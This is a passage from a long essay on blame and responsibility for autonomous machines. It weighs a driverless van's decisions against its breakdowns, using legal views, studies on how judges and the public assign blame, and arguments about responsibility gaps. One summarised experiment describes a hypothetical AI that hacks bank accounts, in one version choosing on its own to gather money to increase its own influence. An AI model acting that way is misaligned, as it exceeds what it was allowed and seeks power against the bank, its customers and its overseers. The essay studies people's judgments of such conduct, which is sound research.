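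A car can also cause harm by following rules that each seemed sensible. *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, an essay from The Atlantic, describes a hypothetical case in which a branch sticks out onto a highway with no oncoming traffic. A human would drift around it across the centre line. An automated car that obeys the ban on crossing a double yellow line might stop suddenly, and the driver behind might hit it. The programmers did not choose the collision when they chose the rule, although they could perhaps have foreseen it.

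Trained models further weaken the connection between a machine's choice and its makers. In conventional software, an engineer can point to the lines of code that rank one course above another. Training a model on examples of driving adjusts a vast number of internal values until its outputs score well, and there may be no single value that ranks two pedestrians above one cyclist. If a van using such a model swerved into a cyclist to avoid two pedestrians, its makers might learn of the preference from the accident. Some philosophers would see a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems fairly answerable because a machine chose the course.

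In *The Folly of Trolleys*, Roff (2018) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from how these cars learn, arguing that anyone who understands the mathematics will see many design choices that matter far more morally than trolley problems. Makers choose the training examples, what the model is rewarded for, how well it must perform in tests, and which streets it will drive on. If they reward prompt deliveries heavily and penalise near misses lightly, they should not be surprised when the van crowds cyclists, even though nobody told it to.

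Whether these choices make the swerve the makers' own depends on what they knew or could have found out. If tests showed the van swerving towards cyclists and the company released it anyway, the company accepted that behaviour, much as Ford accepted the Pinto's crash results. If nobody tested for it, the makers chose to release a van without knowing how it would behave, but they did not choose the swerve. That looks more like carelessness, and they deserve roughly as much blame as a company that never inspected its brake lines. If thorough testing gave no sign of the problem, it is hard to call the swerve their choice. A legislature could still make them pay for the harm, and some have barred the defence that an AI acted on its own, but a company can be liable for a harm it did not choose.

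The same reasoning applies to breakdowns, which complicates the view. A brake line may burst because the company bought cheaper hoses after calculating how many would fail. The company would then have made that trade-off in advance, whereas it might not have foreseen that its trained model would swerve. On this view, the malfunction would then deserve more blame than the decision. Likewise, most participants wanted to punish the company in Viscusi's scenarios, which concerned a faulty electrical system, something closer to a malfunction than to a machine decision.

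Buyers may also have their own reason to resent defects. Viscusi describes a study in which shoppers would pay $1.04 more for a bottle of insecticide that reduced the risk of injury by 5 in 10,000. When the researchers proposed increasing the risk by only 1 in 10,000, 77% refused to buy it, and the rest wanted $2.86 off. Viscusi expects consumers to mind a defect more than the lack of a safety feature they had chosen to do without. The study compared changes in risk and did not measure blame. Its reasoning also depends on the buyer having agreed to a deal, whereas the cyclist never agreed to the van's brakes or its priorities.

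## The view that only the harm should count

A cyclist hit by a delivery van needs the same surgery and misses the same months of work whether the cause was a machine's decision or a malfunction. Some people conclude that policy should aim to reduce such injuries and give no extra weight to those caused by a machine's decision. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) open *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* with a similar thought. They say it should hardly matter to you whether you are run over by a self-driving car or one with a human driver, if the cars and speeds are alike. They are comparing a machine with a human, but the same reasoning applies to a machine's decisions and its malfunctions.

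Economic thinking about law starts from a similar view. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Rachlinski and Wistrich cite, took it as axiomatic in 1970 that accident law exists mainly to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. On this approach, the cause of an accident matters only because it helps people work out how to prevent others like it. Preventing a burst brake line takes a mechanic, for example, while preventing a swerve takes a software engineer. The cause has no bearing on how bad the injury was.

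### Two fleets

Suppose a city must choose between two fleets of driverless vans that would make the same deliveries at the same price. Fleet A would kill six people a year, all because working software chose a course that hit them. Fleet B would kill ten, all through burst brake lines and other breakdowns. The council picks Fleet B because residents find deaths caused by software decisions more disturbing than deaths caused by breakdowns. As a result, four more people die each year than would have died under Fleet A.

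The council's decision implies that six deaths by choice are worse than ten deaths by breakdown, which is true only if a death by choice is more than about 1.67 times as bad. Someone who thinks it is 1.5 times as bad should still prefer Fleet A, because its six deaths by choice would count as only nine deaths by breakdown. People who think only the harm should count treat the two kinds of death as equally bad. They would ask the council what residents gain from a yearly risk of ten in a million instead of six.

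The argument is weaker if the two fleets endanger different people. Suppose all six of Fleet A's victims are cyclists, because its software gives pedestrians priority over them, and the city has 50,000 cyclists. Each cyclist then faces a yearly risk of 120 in a million, against 10 in a million under Fleet B if its breakdowns strike at random. Cyclists could reasonably object to Fleet A even though it harms fewer people in total. Their complaint is about the unequal risk, and it does not depend on a machine having made a choice. People who live on hills would have the same complaint if brakes failed mainly on steep streets.

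### Duties that do not bind a van

Many people think it is wrong for a human to kill one person to save two. Philosophers call the duty not to do so deontological, meaning that it can forbid an act even when the act would have the best results. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue in "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing" that such duties do not apply to robots. Their argument starts from the claim that robots are not really moral agents, according to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of *Robot Ethics 2.0*, the book that contains the chapter. If the duties bind only agents, they do not bind a van, and only the outcomes matter. The van should then swerve whenever swerving does less harm, even where a human driver would be wrong to do so.

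This argument is compatible with humans having duties. It also extends Véliz's objection to the agency view. If the van cannot wrong the cyclist because it feels nothing, its swerve is morally like the fall of a branch, and nobody thinks one falling branch is worse than another that does the same damage. The conclusion would not apply to a machine that met List's conditions for responsibility, since such a machine would presumably have duties too.

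Critics can reply that the van's makers are agents. If a person may not push someone into the road to save two others, it is unclear why that person may build a machine to do it. Supporters can answer that the makers act long before any accident, when they do not know who the cyclist will be and when reducing total harm lowers nearly everyone's risk. This answer works for Fleet A only if its risk is widely spread. If the makers know that cyclists will bear all of it, they are more like a driver who picks a victim.

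### Standards for machines and for people

In *Robophobia* (2022), the law professor Andrew Keane Woods argues that people hold machines to unfair standards, and that this harms humans. Woods worries that people reject a machine that makes mistakes in favour of a human who makes more. People expect near-perfect performance from machines and often say that driverless cars must be far safer than human drivers. They also want explanations for algorithms' decisions, although human officials refuse visas, and human judges issue orders, without giving reasons. Woods leaves open whether robots deserve fair treatment for their own sake.

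Woods thinks people too rarely ask what the alternative is. After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, Arizona's governor shut the programme down. Crashes involving human drivers killed 1,010 people in the state that year, and the governor announced no policy change in response. These totals prove little on their own, because human drivers covered far more miles than Uber's cars. Woods also cites Tesla's reported rate of one crash or similar event for every 3.34 million miles driven with its driver-assistance features on, against a national figure of one for every 492,000 miles. Comparing rates is better, but this comparison still favours Tesla, because drivers use such features mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

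In the most demanding part of the argument, Woods would sometimes allow self-driving cars that are 20% worse than human drivers, if there was good reason to expect them to become much better soon. Anyone who counts only harm, and counts future harm equally, should find this hard to reject. But people would be hurt in the early years for a benefit that others receive later, and the expected benefit would rest on a forecast, probably one made by the company selling the cars.

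Woods thinks suspicion of machines is sometimes justified. An algorithm that saves lives overall might harm a disadvantaged group or give its owner too much power, and people sometimes trust machines more than they should. Nearly all of Woods's evidence compares machines with humans, so it cannot show that people judge a machine's choices unfairly compared with its breakdowns. Still, the council should have asked the question about alternatives before it picked Fleet B.

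### What 967 judges decided

Rachlinski and Wistrich tested whether judges share this suspicion. They gave short accident cases to 967 judges, most from American state courts. In every version, a taxi company ran both self-driving and human-driven cars, with similar accident rates. Light reflecting off a mirrored building made the road look clear to either the car's sensors or the driver, and the taxi hit a pedestrian.

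In one group, 531 of the judges divided the fault between the taxi and a pedestrian who had been jaywalking and glanced at her phone. The other 436 read about a pedestrian on a crosswalk. In their case, the company had accepted full liability and settled the medical bills and lost wages, so they only had to decide the amount for pain and suffering.

| Measure | Self-driving taxi | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
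| Average share of fault | 52% | 43% |
| Judges who gave the taxi at least half the fault | 67% | 51% |
| Mean damages | $330,000 | $256,000 |
| Median damages | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Number of judges who awarded nothing | 9 | 21 |

The difference in fault is not clearly a mistake. Fault depends on conduct as well as harm, and Rachlinski and Wistrich concede that the judges may have had a reason. A human driver can cause a serious accident through a moment's inattention, while a self-driving car's failure probably results from decisions or omissions by a team of engineers, who may not have tested it properly. This reasoning is close to the view that a machine's choices belong to its makers.

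The difference in damages is harder to defend. The law tells judges to base compensation for pain only on the harm, which was the same in both versions, and the same company was paying. The effect was subtle. The medians were equal, and a few very large awards pulled up both means. The difference was still significant in a statistical analysis that allowed for this, and the clearest contrast was in how many judges awarded nothing. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest an innocent explanation: judges may have imagined the self-driving taxi hitting the pedestrian faster, because human drivers often brake at the last moment.

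Some of the judges' reactions had nothing to do with machines. In two of the states, the human driver had a name, and judges gave "Brad" 39% of the fault on average, "DeShawn" 43% and "Bonnie" 47%. Bonnie's share was statistically indistinguishable from the self-driving car's.

The study compares a machine with a human, so it does not test whether people judge a machine's decisions differently from its malfunctions. The glare made the taxi perform worse, but nothing in the taxi broke, and its software did not trade the pedestrian's safety against anyone else's. Testing this difference would have required one version in which a sensor failed and another in which the taxi hit the pedestrian to avoid hitting someone else.

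### Betrayal by a safety product

Rachlinski and Wistrich think a sense of betrayal may explain some of the hostility to self-driving cars. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff reported in *Betrayal Aversion* (2003) that people react more strongly to harm from something that was supposed to protect them. Participants responded more negatively to a burglary by a security guard than to one by an ordinary thief. Students awarded punitive damages more often, and in larger amounts, when a defective fire alarm had started a fire than when a defective refrigerator had. Both of those defects were malfunctions, so betrayal can make a malfunction seem worse too. People might be especially angry, for example, when the brakes fail on a van that was sold on their reliability.

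People will also accept more danger to avoid betrayal. In another of the 2003 experiments, participants chose between two cars with different airbags. In a serious crash, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill them. More than two-thirds of participants chose the first car, although its total risk was about twice as high. When the choice was between risks of 2% and 1.01% with no betrayal involved, people picked the lower one.

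The arithmetic used for the two fleets would justify that choice only if a death caused by the airbag were about 100 times as bad as a death from the impact. The preference also varies with factors that don't affect the danger. Koehler and Gershoff (2011), in *Safety First?*, found that people were more willing to take the safer option when the product betrayed them by failing to act rather than by acting, when they saw the risks displayed visually, and when they were choosing for someone else. If the finding about omissions carries over to vans, a swerve should feel more like a betrayal than a failure to stop does. This would help explain why people react differently to the two, but it would not show that the swerve deserves more blame.

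Similar feelings can affect public health. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) describes an experiment with 888 US residents in March 2021. More than a third were averse to betrayal, and the aversion reduced acceptance of vaccines by 8–26%.

Researchers disagree about whether an object can betray anyone. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) explains that some use "betrayal" only when a person intentionally betrays another out of self-interest, while others apply it to any product that causes the harm it should prevent. On the narrower definition, the van cannot betray the cyclist, but its makers could, for instance by advertising it as safe for cyclists while ranking them last. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) reports that participants in six countries were generally less willing to take a risk when another person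 determined the outcome than when chance did, although the payoffs and probabilities were the same. This difference between human choice and chance resembles the one between the swerve and the burst line, but the study involved no machine.

Defenders of betrayal aversion reply that broken trust is a harm in its own right. A family whose daughter is killed by her own airbag may never trust a carmaker or a safety regulator again. There is also evidence that the aversion does some good. *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* (Aimone and Houser, 2011) reports laboratory experiments in which groups with betrayal-averse members reached higher levels of reciprocity and more profitable exchange than groups without them. Those participants were dealing with other people, who have a reason to behave well if cheating will lose them partners. That incentive doesn't apply to a brake line or a planning program,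 but it does apply to the company that sells them.

Someone who counts only harm can include the harm caused by a loss of trust. Suppose human drivers making the same deliveries would kill fourteen people a year. If anger at Fleet A's swerves led the council to bring the drivers back, eight more people would die each year than with Fleet A. Fleet B, which kills ten people a year, might then be the better choice because residents would tolerate it. This is a good reason for the council to take public reactions seriously, but it doesn't justify those reactions. If residents would accept Fleet A after a clear explanation of the figures, the council should try explaining them before it chooses a fleet that kills four more people a year.

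### What a choice predicts

A stronger reason to treat the swerve differently is that it shows how other vans will behave. Engineers may learn little about the rest of the fleet from one burst hose, and a human driver's swerve is evidence mainly about that driver. But if the software swerves into a cyclist, every van running it will do the same in the same situation. If each of 10,000 vans would meet that situation once in 1,000 years of driving, the fleet would meet it about ten times a year.

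Some malfunctions also repeat, which is a problem for this argument. The coding error that drops the braking command is in every van too, and a bad batch of hoses may burst one after another. The mistake about the shadow will also recur. A cause shared by the vans predicts repetition, and both breakdowns and choices can have one.

In one respect, a choice does reveal more than a coding error. The error recurs only under the conditions that trigger it, but software that ranks cyclists below pedestrians may apply that ranking whenever it has to weigh one against the other. The ranking might also affect how much room the van leaves when it passes a bicycle. So after a swerve, investigators have reason to examine situations very unlike the accident.

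Repetition also multiplies any good the choice does. Suppose each swerve injures one cyclist, and braking in a straight line would injure both pedestrians with probability *q*. Over ten encounters, swerving injures ten people and braking injures an average of 20 × *q*. If *q* is above 50%, swerving does less harm, so the fleet should keep swerving unless this distributes the risk unacceptably. If *q* is 30%, braking would injure six people on average, and each year with the old software causes four extra injuries. The dropped braking command has no such benefit to offset its harm.

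How long the harm continues depends on how easily somebody can stop it. Woods points out that engineers can correct a machine in ways that nobody can correct a human. One update could change the ranking in all 10,000 vans, but a mechanic would have to replace the brake lines on each van individually. The swerve may therefore be the less dangerous problem if the company acts quickly, but the more dangerous one if the company ignores it. On the view that only harm counts, a heavier penalty for the swerve makes sense if it gets the software changed sooner. By the same reasoning, a company that knowingly leaves a bad batch of hoses on the road should also face a heavier penalty.

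## Whether people judge a machine's choice more harshly than its breakdown

The agency view predicts that people will blame a machine more for an unjustified swerve than for a burst brake line, but few psychologists have tested this. Most experiments on blame and machines compare a machine with a human, and most of those that compare two machines don't include a breakdown. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from studies of related questions, such as whether people blame a machine more when it had information about a danger.

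### Dropping a toy and throwing it away

Van der Woerdt and Haselager, in *When robots appear to have a mind* (2019), compared two ways the same machine could fail. They filmed NAO robots, which are small humanoids, failing at simple tasks. In one task, the robot had to pick up a toy giraffe and put it in a box. About half of the 63 participants saw it drop the giraffe on the way. The others saw it grasp the giraffe properly and then throw it away. Each participant watched seven failures, all of the same kind, and answered questions after each one.

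The experiment applied Weiner's distinction between controllable and uncontrollable causes to robots. Dropping the toy was supposed to look like a lack of ability, and throwing it was supposed to look like a lack of effort. The table gives the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Robot dropped things | Robot threw things away | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
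| Agency | 2.12 | 2.80 | Yes |
| Blame | 1.55 | 2.04 | Yes |
| Disappointment | 1.18 | 1.53 | Yes |
| Anger | 2.30 | 2.48 | No |
| Wish to put the robot away | 1.81 | 1.94 | No |

People blamed the robot more for throwing than for dropping, as the agency view predicts, but their average blame for throwing was still only 2.04, near the bottom of the scale. Participants flatly denied that the robot had humanlike qualities in 26% of their answers about throwing and 44% of those about dropping. In Weiner's research on humans, a lack of effort tends to provoke anger and rejection as well as blame, but with the robots it produced only blame and mild disappointment.

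It's also unclear whether agency explains the extra blame. When van der Woerdt and Haselager controlled for how much agency people saw in the robot, the difference in blame between throwing and dropping disappeared. That fits the agency view, but the difference also disappeared when they controlled for how predictable the robot seemed. Throwing a giraffe across the room is surprising, and surprise alone might lead people to blame the robot. The participants gave all these ratings at the same time, so the data can't show which rating influenced the others. Van der Woerdt and Haselager add that people may have identified with the throwing robot because it seemed playful or stubborn.

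These explanations make different predictions about the van. If surprise causes blame, a burst brake line should attract some too, because few people expect one. The swerve should also attract less blame once the public has heard about several like it, even though the van chooses in the same way.

Neither failure closely matches the van's accidents. Nothing in the robot visibly broke when it dropped the giraffe, so the drop looks more like poor performance than a malfunction. Throwing the toy might have seemed like a glitch to some viewers, since the robot was supposed to put it in a box. Nobody was hurt in either case.

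### A robot that kills a worker

*Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Fosso Wamba, 2022) compared deliberate harm by a machine with harm from an explicitly described malfunction in the same machine. In the first experiment, 276 US adults read about George, an intelligent factory robot that crushes the head of a worker called Lucy. In one version, George has learned that it can work faster without her and kills her intentionally. In another, it has a technical malfunction, does not recognise her and kills her unintentionally. A third version leaves George's intent unspecified. Two further experiments replaced the death, first with a minor injury and then with harm to a company. In all three experiments, people blamed the AI more when the harm seemed intentional.

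This is the most direct evidence that people judge a machine's choice more harshly than its breakdown, but the story makes that result hard to avoid. Participants in the intentional version learn that George killed Lucy on purpose for a selfish reason. The van's software has no such motive, and nobody says that it "intentionally" hit anyone, so the experiment compares something like murder with an accident.

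The accidental version also has a problem because it combines two of the van's cases. George malfunctions, like the van with the burst line, and also fails to recognise Lucy, like the van that mistakes the cyclist for a shadow. If people blamed George less in this version, they might have been excusing the malfunction, the failure to recognise her, or both.

In two of the experiments, perceived feelings and consciousness seemed to explain the extra blame better than a perceived ability to plan and reason. This fits poorly with the agency view, which explains blame mainly by planning and control. However, in the first experiment, only the intentional version ended with a remark that it was unclear whether George felt remorse. That remark could have prompted people to think of the robot as having feelings.

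### Following an order and choosing to hack

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much an AI system decided for itself. Participants from the UK and US read that a widely used AI had hacked hundreds of accounts at a bank, causing millions of dollars in losses. In one version, a user had told it to make money by breaking into accounts there. In another, he had asked it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI had chosen hacking after considering various options. In the last, the AI also chose the goal. After the user mentioned his political ambitions, it concluded that money would increase the AI's own influence and set out to obtain it.

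Participants gave the AI an average of 47 out of 100 for blame when it followed an order to hack, and 74 when it chose hacking itself. The average was 73 when it also chose the goal, so choosing the goal did not increase the blame. The van's goal of delivering parcels is set by its makers. If people respond to the van as they did to this AI, choosing a harmful way to reach that goal may be enough to attract the blame.

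Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Together, the two experiments show how much the choice mattered for AI and human hackers.

| Who did the hacking | Blame for following an order to hack | Blame for choosing to hack |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 47 | 74 |
| Human | 87 | 94 |

Choosing to hack, rather than being told to, raised blame by more than 25 points for the AI but by only 7 for the human. This is probably partly because the human's blame was already at 87 out of 100, which left little room for it to rise. Carro and Lagnado also suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse an order. A human who breaks into a bank because a chatbot told him to has still made a choice, so the difference between following an order and acting on his own is smaller for him than for an AI.

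None of these versions contained a malfunction. The first comparison is between a machine that obeys a harmful instruction and one that chooses a harmful course itself. Testing a breakdown would require a version in which the user asked for something innocent and a fault transferred other people's money into his account. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that people would blame the AI less for this than for choosing to hack, but obeying an order differs from malfunctioning because an obedient AI still finds the bank's security flaws and gets past its protections, whereas a faulty one might not have represented the theft at all.

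The stories also differ in the user's behavior, which is malicious when he orders the hacking and only vague when he doesn't. Participants rated him and the AI on separate scales, so they could blame him more without blaming the AI less, but many may still have blamed the AI less because they blamed him more.

### What the machine knew

The van that swerves has recognised the cyclist, unlike the van that sees a shadow. Stuart and Kneer tested a similar difference in the experiment with 513 people that compared a robot with a human and a company. In their story, a farm manager called Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Half of the participants read that Jarvis knew about the pollution, and half read that Jarvis did not. Comparing only the responses about the robot shows whether people judge a machine differently when it knows about the harm.

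Leaving the other factors aside, what Jarvis knew explained about 22% of the variation in blame, while whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot explained about 4%. On average, people judged the action wrong if Jarvis had known and not wrong otherwise, even when Jarvis was a robot. The effect of knowledge on blame did not differ significantly between the three, although the difference was close to significant.

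This result suggests that people would blame the van more for swerving than for its mistake about the shadow. It is less relevant to the burst line, because the unknowing robot still chose to use the fertiliser and nothing in it had broken.

In a follow-up with 347 people, Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), asked how capable a robot must be before people treat it as reckless, meaning that it knows about a serious risk and goes ahead anyway. This time, Jarvis was always a robot that was aware of a 20% chance of polluting the groundwater. What varied was its sophistication:

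- The simplest robot had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar", but not "pollution" or "human health".
- A more advanced one had those concepts too, and could form and test ideas about what humans were thinking.
- The most advanced one also had something comparable to human emotions. It learned "distress", for example, from having a low battery.

People blamed the simplest robot significantly less than the other two and were much less willing to say that it knew about the danger. Adding quasi-emotions to the more advanced robot made no significant difference. Unlike in the experiments about George, these judgments seemed to depend on a robot's apparent grasp of human minds rather than its apparent feelings.

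Kneer and Stuart compared machines that all made the same risky choice, so their experiment can't show whether people judge a choice more harshly than a breakdown. It does suggest that any such gap should depend on the machine. People might put little blame on a van for swerving if they regard it as a simple device, even if its software ranked the cyclist last. However, participants judged the three robots' actions about equally wrong. On the agency view, differences in perceived agency should appear most clearly in judgments of wrongness, but here they appeared only in judgments of blame.

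### The same accident with a different label

After most accidents, the public doesn't know whether the machine chose badly or broke. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, studied how people respond in that situation. They wrote 24 short accident reports and changed little between versions except what the machine was called. In one report, a fabrication machine was moving a sharp metal rod along the production line when the rod impaled a car worker in the shoulder. Some participants read about "an autonomous fabrication robot" and others about "a fabrication machine". The reports didn't mention a decision or a fault.

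On seven-point scales, the 145 participants rated the robots about 0.27 points higher than the machines on agency and about 0.29 points higher on blame. A second experiment with 143 people produced similar differences. Those participants thought both robots and machines had almost no feelings, so perceived feelings could not explain why they blamed robots more.

Dawtry and Callan argue that the label made people see agency, and that seeing agency led them to blame. Psychologists such as Alicke might reply that the blame came first. The third experiment makes this less likely. Its 282 participants read about either a more or a less sophisticated military robot and rated its agency before learning that it had fired its machine gun in unclear circumstances and that a girl had died. Anger about her death therefore could not have influenced the agency ratings. The more sophisticated robot received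 more blame, averaging 3.53 out of 7 against 2.95 for the less sophisticated one.

All three experiments compare one machine with another, and they show that perceived agency can increase blame when the cause of an accident is unknown. They don't show how much of this extra blame would remain if investigators then found a broken part. Perhaps none would, but if some did, people would judge a sophisticated van more harshly than a simple one even for a burst brake line. More perceived agency would then raise blame for both choices and breakdowns, and the gap between them might not grow.

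### Intentions and outcomes

In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They presented dozens of scenarios to nearly 6,000 people in the US, describing each action as either a human's or a machine's, and concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If that were strictly true, people should judge a swerve and a burst brake line equally harshly when they cause the same injury.

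The claim is a summary of a statistical model, and the model is less absolute. It predicts how wrong an action seems (*W*) from how harmful (*H*) and how intentional (*I*) people thought it was, with all three on scales from 0 to 1:

*W* = *B*₁*H* + *B*₂*I* + *B*₃*HI*, plus a term for each person's general strictness

The last product, *HI*, lets the effect of intention increase with harm. At any level of harm, moving from no intention to full intention changes perceived wrongness by *B*₂ + *B*₃*H*. Hidalgo and colleagues estimated *B*₂ at −0.156 for machines and −0.142 for humans, and *B*₃ at 0.354 and 0.540, respectively. At maximum harm, full intention therefore adds about 0.20 to the perceived wrongness of a machine's action and 0.40 to that of a human's. People take a machine's apparent intentions into account, but only about half as much as a human's.

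The other half of the claim rests on *B*₁, which measures how much harm affects people's judgments when nobody intended it. The estimates are 0.368 for machines and 0.208 for humans, so people hold unintended harm against machines more. When a car crashed because a tree fell or someone jumped into the road, participants saw more intention in a self-driving car than in a human driver. They seem to have excused the driver as unlucky but treated the car as having made an error.

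Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge an important weakness in the model. Describing an actor as a machine changes how harmful and intentional the action seems, as well as how wrong it seems, so the model predicts one effect of the description from others. People may also call an action more harmful because they disapprove of it. In Kneer and Stuart's experiment, which varied the outcome itself, blame did not differ significantly according to whether the pollution made anyone ill. Severity may matter more across very different scenarios, such as a misused flag and a fatal shooting, than between two versions of one story.

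The tsunami scenarios compare an algorithm's decision with a politician's, so they can't show whether people judge a machine's choice more harshly than its breakdown. In the scenarios, a politician or an algorithm must decide how to evacuate a town of 10,000 people. One plan is certain to save half of them, and the other has a 50% chance of saving everyone and a 50% chance of failing. Participants judged the algorithm more harshly than the politician when the gamble failed, but judged the two about equally when either chose the certain plan. No scenario had the algorithm choose the certain plan and a fault then wreck the evacuation, and people might have judged that just as harshly as the failed gamble.

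People don't always judge machines more harshly than humans. In scenarios about unfair hiring, promotion and university admissions, Hidalgo and colleagues found that participants judged humans more severely and saw their actions as more intentional. Bigman and colleagues similarly found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated by sex in hiring than when a person did, largely because they saw less prejudice in the algorithm. These studies also compare machines with humans. Testing whether people mind an algorithm's choice more than its breakdown would require comparing reactions to an algorithm that learned to rank women lower with reactions to one that lost their applications because of a bug.

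### How far the results agree

In all the comparisons between machines, people blamed a machine more when it seemed to have chosen, to have known, or to be capable of either. As a share of the full scale, blame rose by about 5% when a machine was described as an "autonomous robot", by 12% when a robot threw things instead of dropping them, and by 26% when an AI chose to hack instead of obeying an order. The effect tends to be larger when the machine's decision is more explicit in the story.

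Hidalgo and colleagues' findings do not contradict this, because intention can matter less for machines than for humans and still matter. Suppose people give a human driver 8 points of blame for an unjustified swerve and 2 for an unavoidable brake failure, and give the van 7 and 4. They judge the van more by its outcome than they do the driver, since they blame it more for the brake failure, but they still blame it 3 points more for the swerve than for the failure.

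Experiments conflict on whether the gap is smaller for machines than for humans. Hidalgo and colleagues' estimates suggest it is about half as large, Stuart and Kneer found no significant difference, and in Carro and Lagnado's experiments the gap was larger for the AI. But they measured different gaps. Hidalgo and colleagues relied on how intentional an action seemed, Stuart and Kneer varied what the agent knew, and Carro and Lagnado varied who had the idea. A human who obeys an order could have refused, so following orders may excuse a machine but not a person.

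Most people would therefore probably blame the van more for an unjustified swerve than for a burst brake line. The evidence that they would also be angrier or more eager to take the van off the road is much weaker. The only experiment covered here that measured such reactions after two kinds of machine failure found no difference, although with 63 participants it could have missed a small one. Reactions to a justified swerve are even harder to predict, because under the Path Model a good reason reduces blame.

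### An experiment with the four vans

No study seems to have compared a machine's ordinary decision with a malfunction that causes the same harm, while also including humans in matching cases. The four accidents from the beginning could supply most of the conditions for such an experiment. It would also need a case in which the van swerves without good reason, because a good reason might hide any tendency to blame the van for choosing.

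| Cause | Driverless van | Van with a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Burst brake line | The software brakes, but the line bursts | The driver brakes, but the line bursts |
| Coding error | An error drops the software's braking command | An error drops the command from the driver's pedal |
| Mistaken shadow | The software takes the cyclist for a shadow | The driver takes the cyclist for a shadow |
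| Justified swerve | The software swerves into the cyclist to avoid two pedestrians | The driver does the same |
| Unjustified swerve | The software swerves into the cyclist to avoid scratching a parked car | The driver does the same |

Each participant would read one of the ten versions. The street, the speed and the cyclist's injuries would be the same in all of them, and the pedestrians and the parked car would always be present and unharmed. Every version would describe the cause of its accident as equally rare, and participants would rate how surprised they were. This would help separate the effect of choice from the effect of surprise, which van der Woerdt and Haselager could not do. The text would avoid words such as "decided" and "intentionally" and report only what the software had detected and which courses it had compared.

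Participants would then rate how wrong the action was, how much blame the van or driver deserved, how angry they felt and whether the van should stay on the road. They would rate the company separately, so that they could blame the makers without also blaming the van.

Comparing judgments of the unjustified swerve and the burst line would answer the main question. Judgments of the coding error would show whether people agree with Floridi and colleagues, who trace such errors to the design. If they do, they should judge the coding error more like a design choice than a broken part, at least when rating the company. Judgments of the mistaken shadow would show whether selecting a course is enough for blame or whether the van must also have recognised the person it hit.

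To help explain any gap, researchers could also describe the driverless van as either simple or sophisticated and ask about its agency before the accident, as Dawtry and Callan did with the military robot. If agency causes the gap, the gap should be wider for the sophisticated van. Researchers could also vary whether the company's own tests had revealed the problem. On the view that a machine's choices belong to its makers, blame for the company should depend mainly on what it knew, whether the danger came from a faulty brake hose or from how the van ranked cyclists and pedestrians.

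The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the gap between the unjustified swerve and the burst line is 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's ratings vary) for human drivers and 0.3 for vans. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two such gaps, researners need roughly 32 / *d*² people in each group. Here *d* is 0.3, so they would need about 360 per group, or 3,600 for the ten versions. This is achievable, since Hidalgo and colleagues recruited more people than that. A study the size of van der Woerdt and Haselager's would have about six people per version.

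Participants would still be reading about an accident on a screen. Van der Woerdt and Haselager suspect that people are more likely to hold robots responsible when they deal with them in person, so the main comparison would be worth repeating in a driving simulator, with participants riding the bicycle.

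## Who receives the blame

People can blame a burst brake line on whoever made the hose or should have replaced it, but when a self-driving van decides to swerve and hits a cyclist, they can blame the van as well. This could help the company if people direct their anger at the van instead of its makers, and it could hurt the cyclist, who cannot collect money from a van. Some philosophers argue that nobody deserves the blame for the harm certain machine decisions cause.

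### The responsibility gap

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* starts with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for things they use. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, the person who lit it is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Whoever has control is responsible, and the manufacturer passes control to the user through an operating manual that explains what the machine will do. The burst brake line fits this scheme, because a van that cannot stop is not doing what its manual describes.

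Matthias argues that nobody has enough control over some machines that learn to be responsible for what they do. One example is a Mars vehicle that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses those records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. Its operator gave no command that sent it there. Its programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. Machines that learn by trial and error have to make some errors, so the accident does not show that anyone programmed the vehicle badly. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

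Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to war. In a passage that Kneer and Christen quote in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error. He argues that the programmers and the commanding officer could not control what the aircraft decided, and that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths, so he wants such weapons banned.

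Both arguments depend on the machine having made a decision. If a broken latch had released the bomb, investigators would have looked for a careless mechanic or a bad supplier in the usual way.

One strong reply is that people can answer for what they supervise. Kneer and Christen attribute this view to the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who applies it to machines as well as human subordinates. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, similarly argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. A general need not foresee a particular bombing to be responsible for sending out an aircraft whose behaviour nobody could predict. The van's company likewise chooses the streets, decides when testing is finished and can recall the fleet. Matthias partly agrees, allowing that a company might be responsible for selling a learning elevator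 without warning buyers of its dangers.

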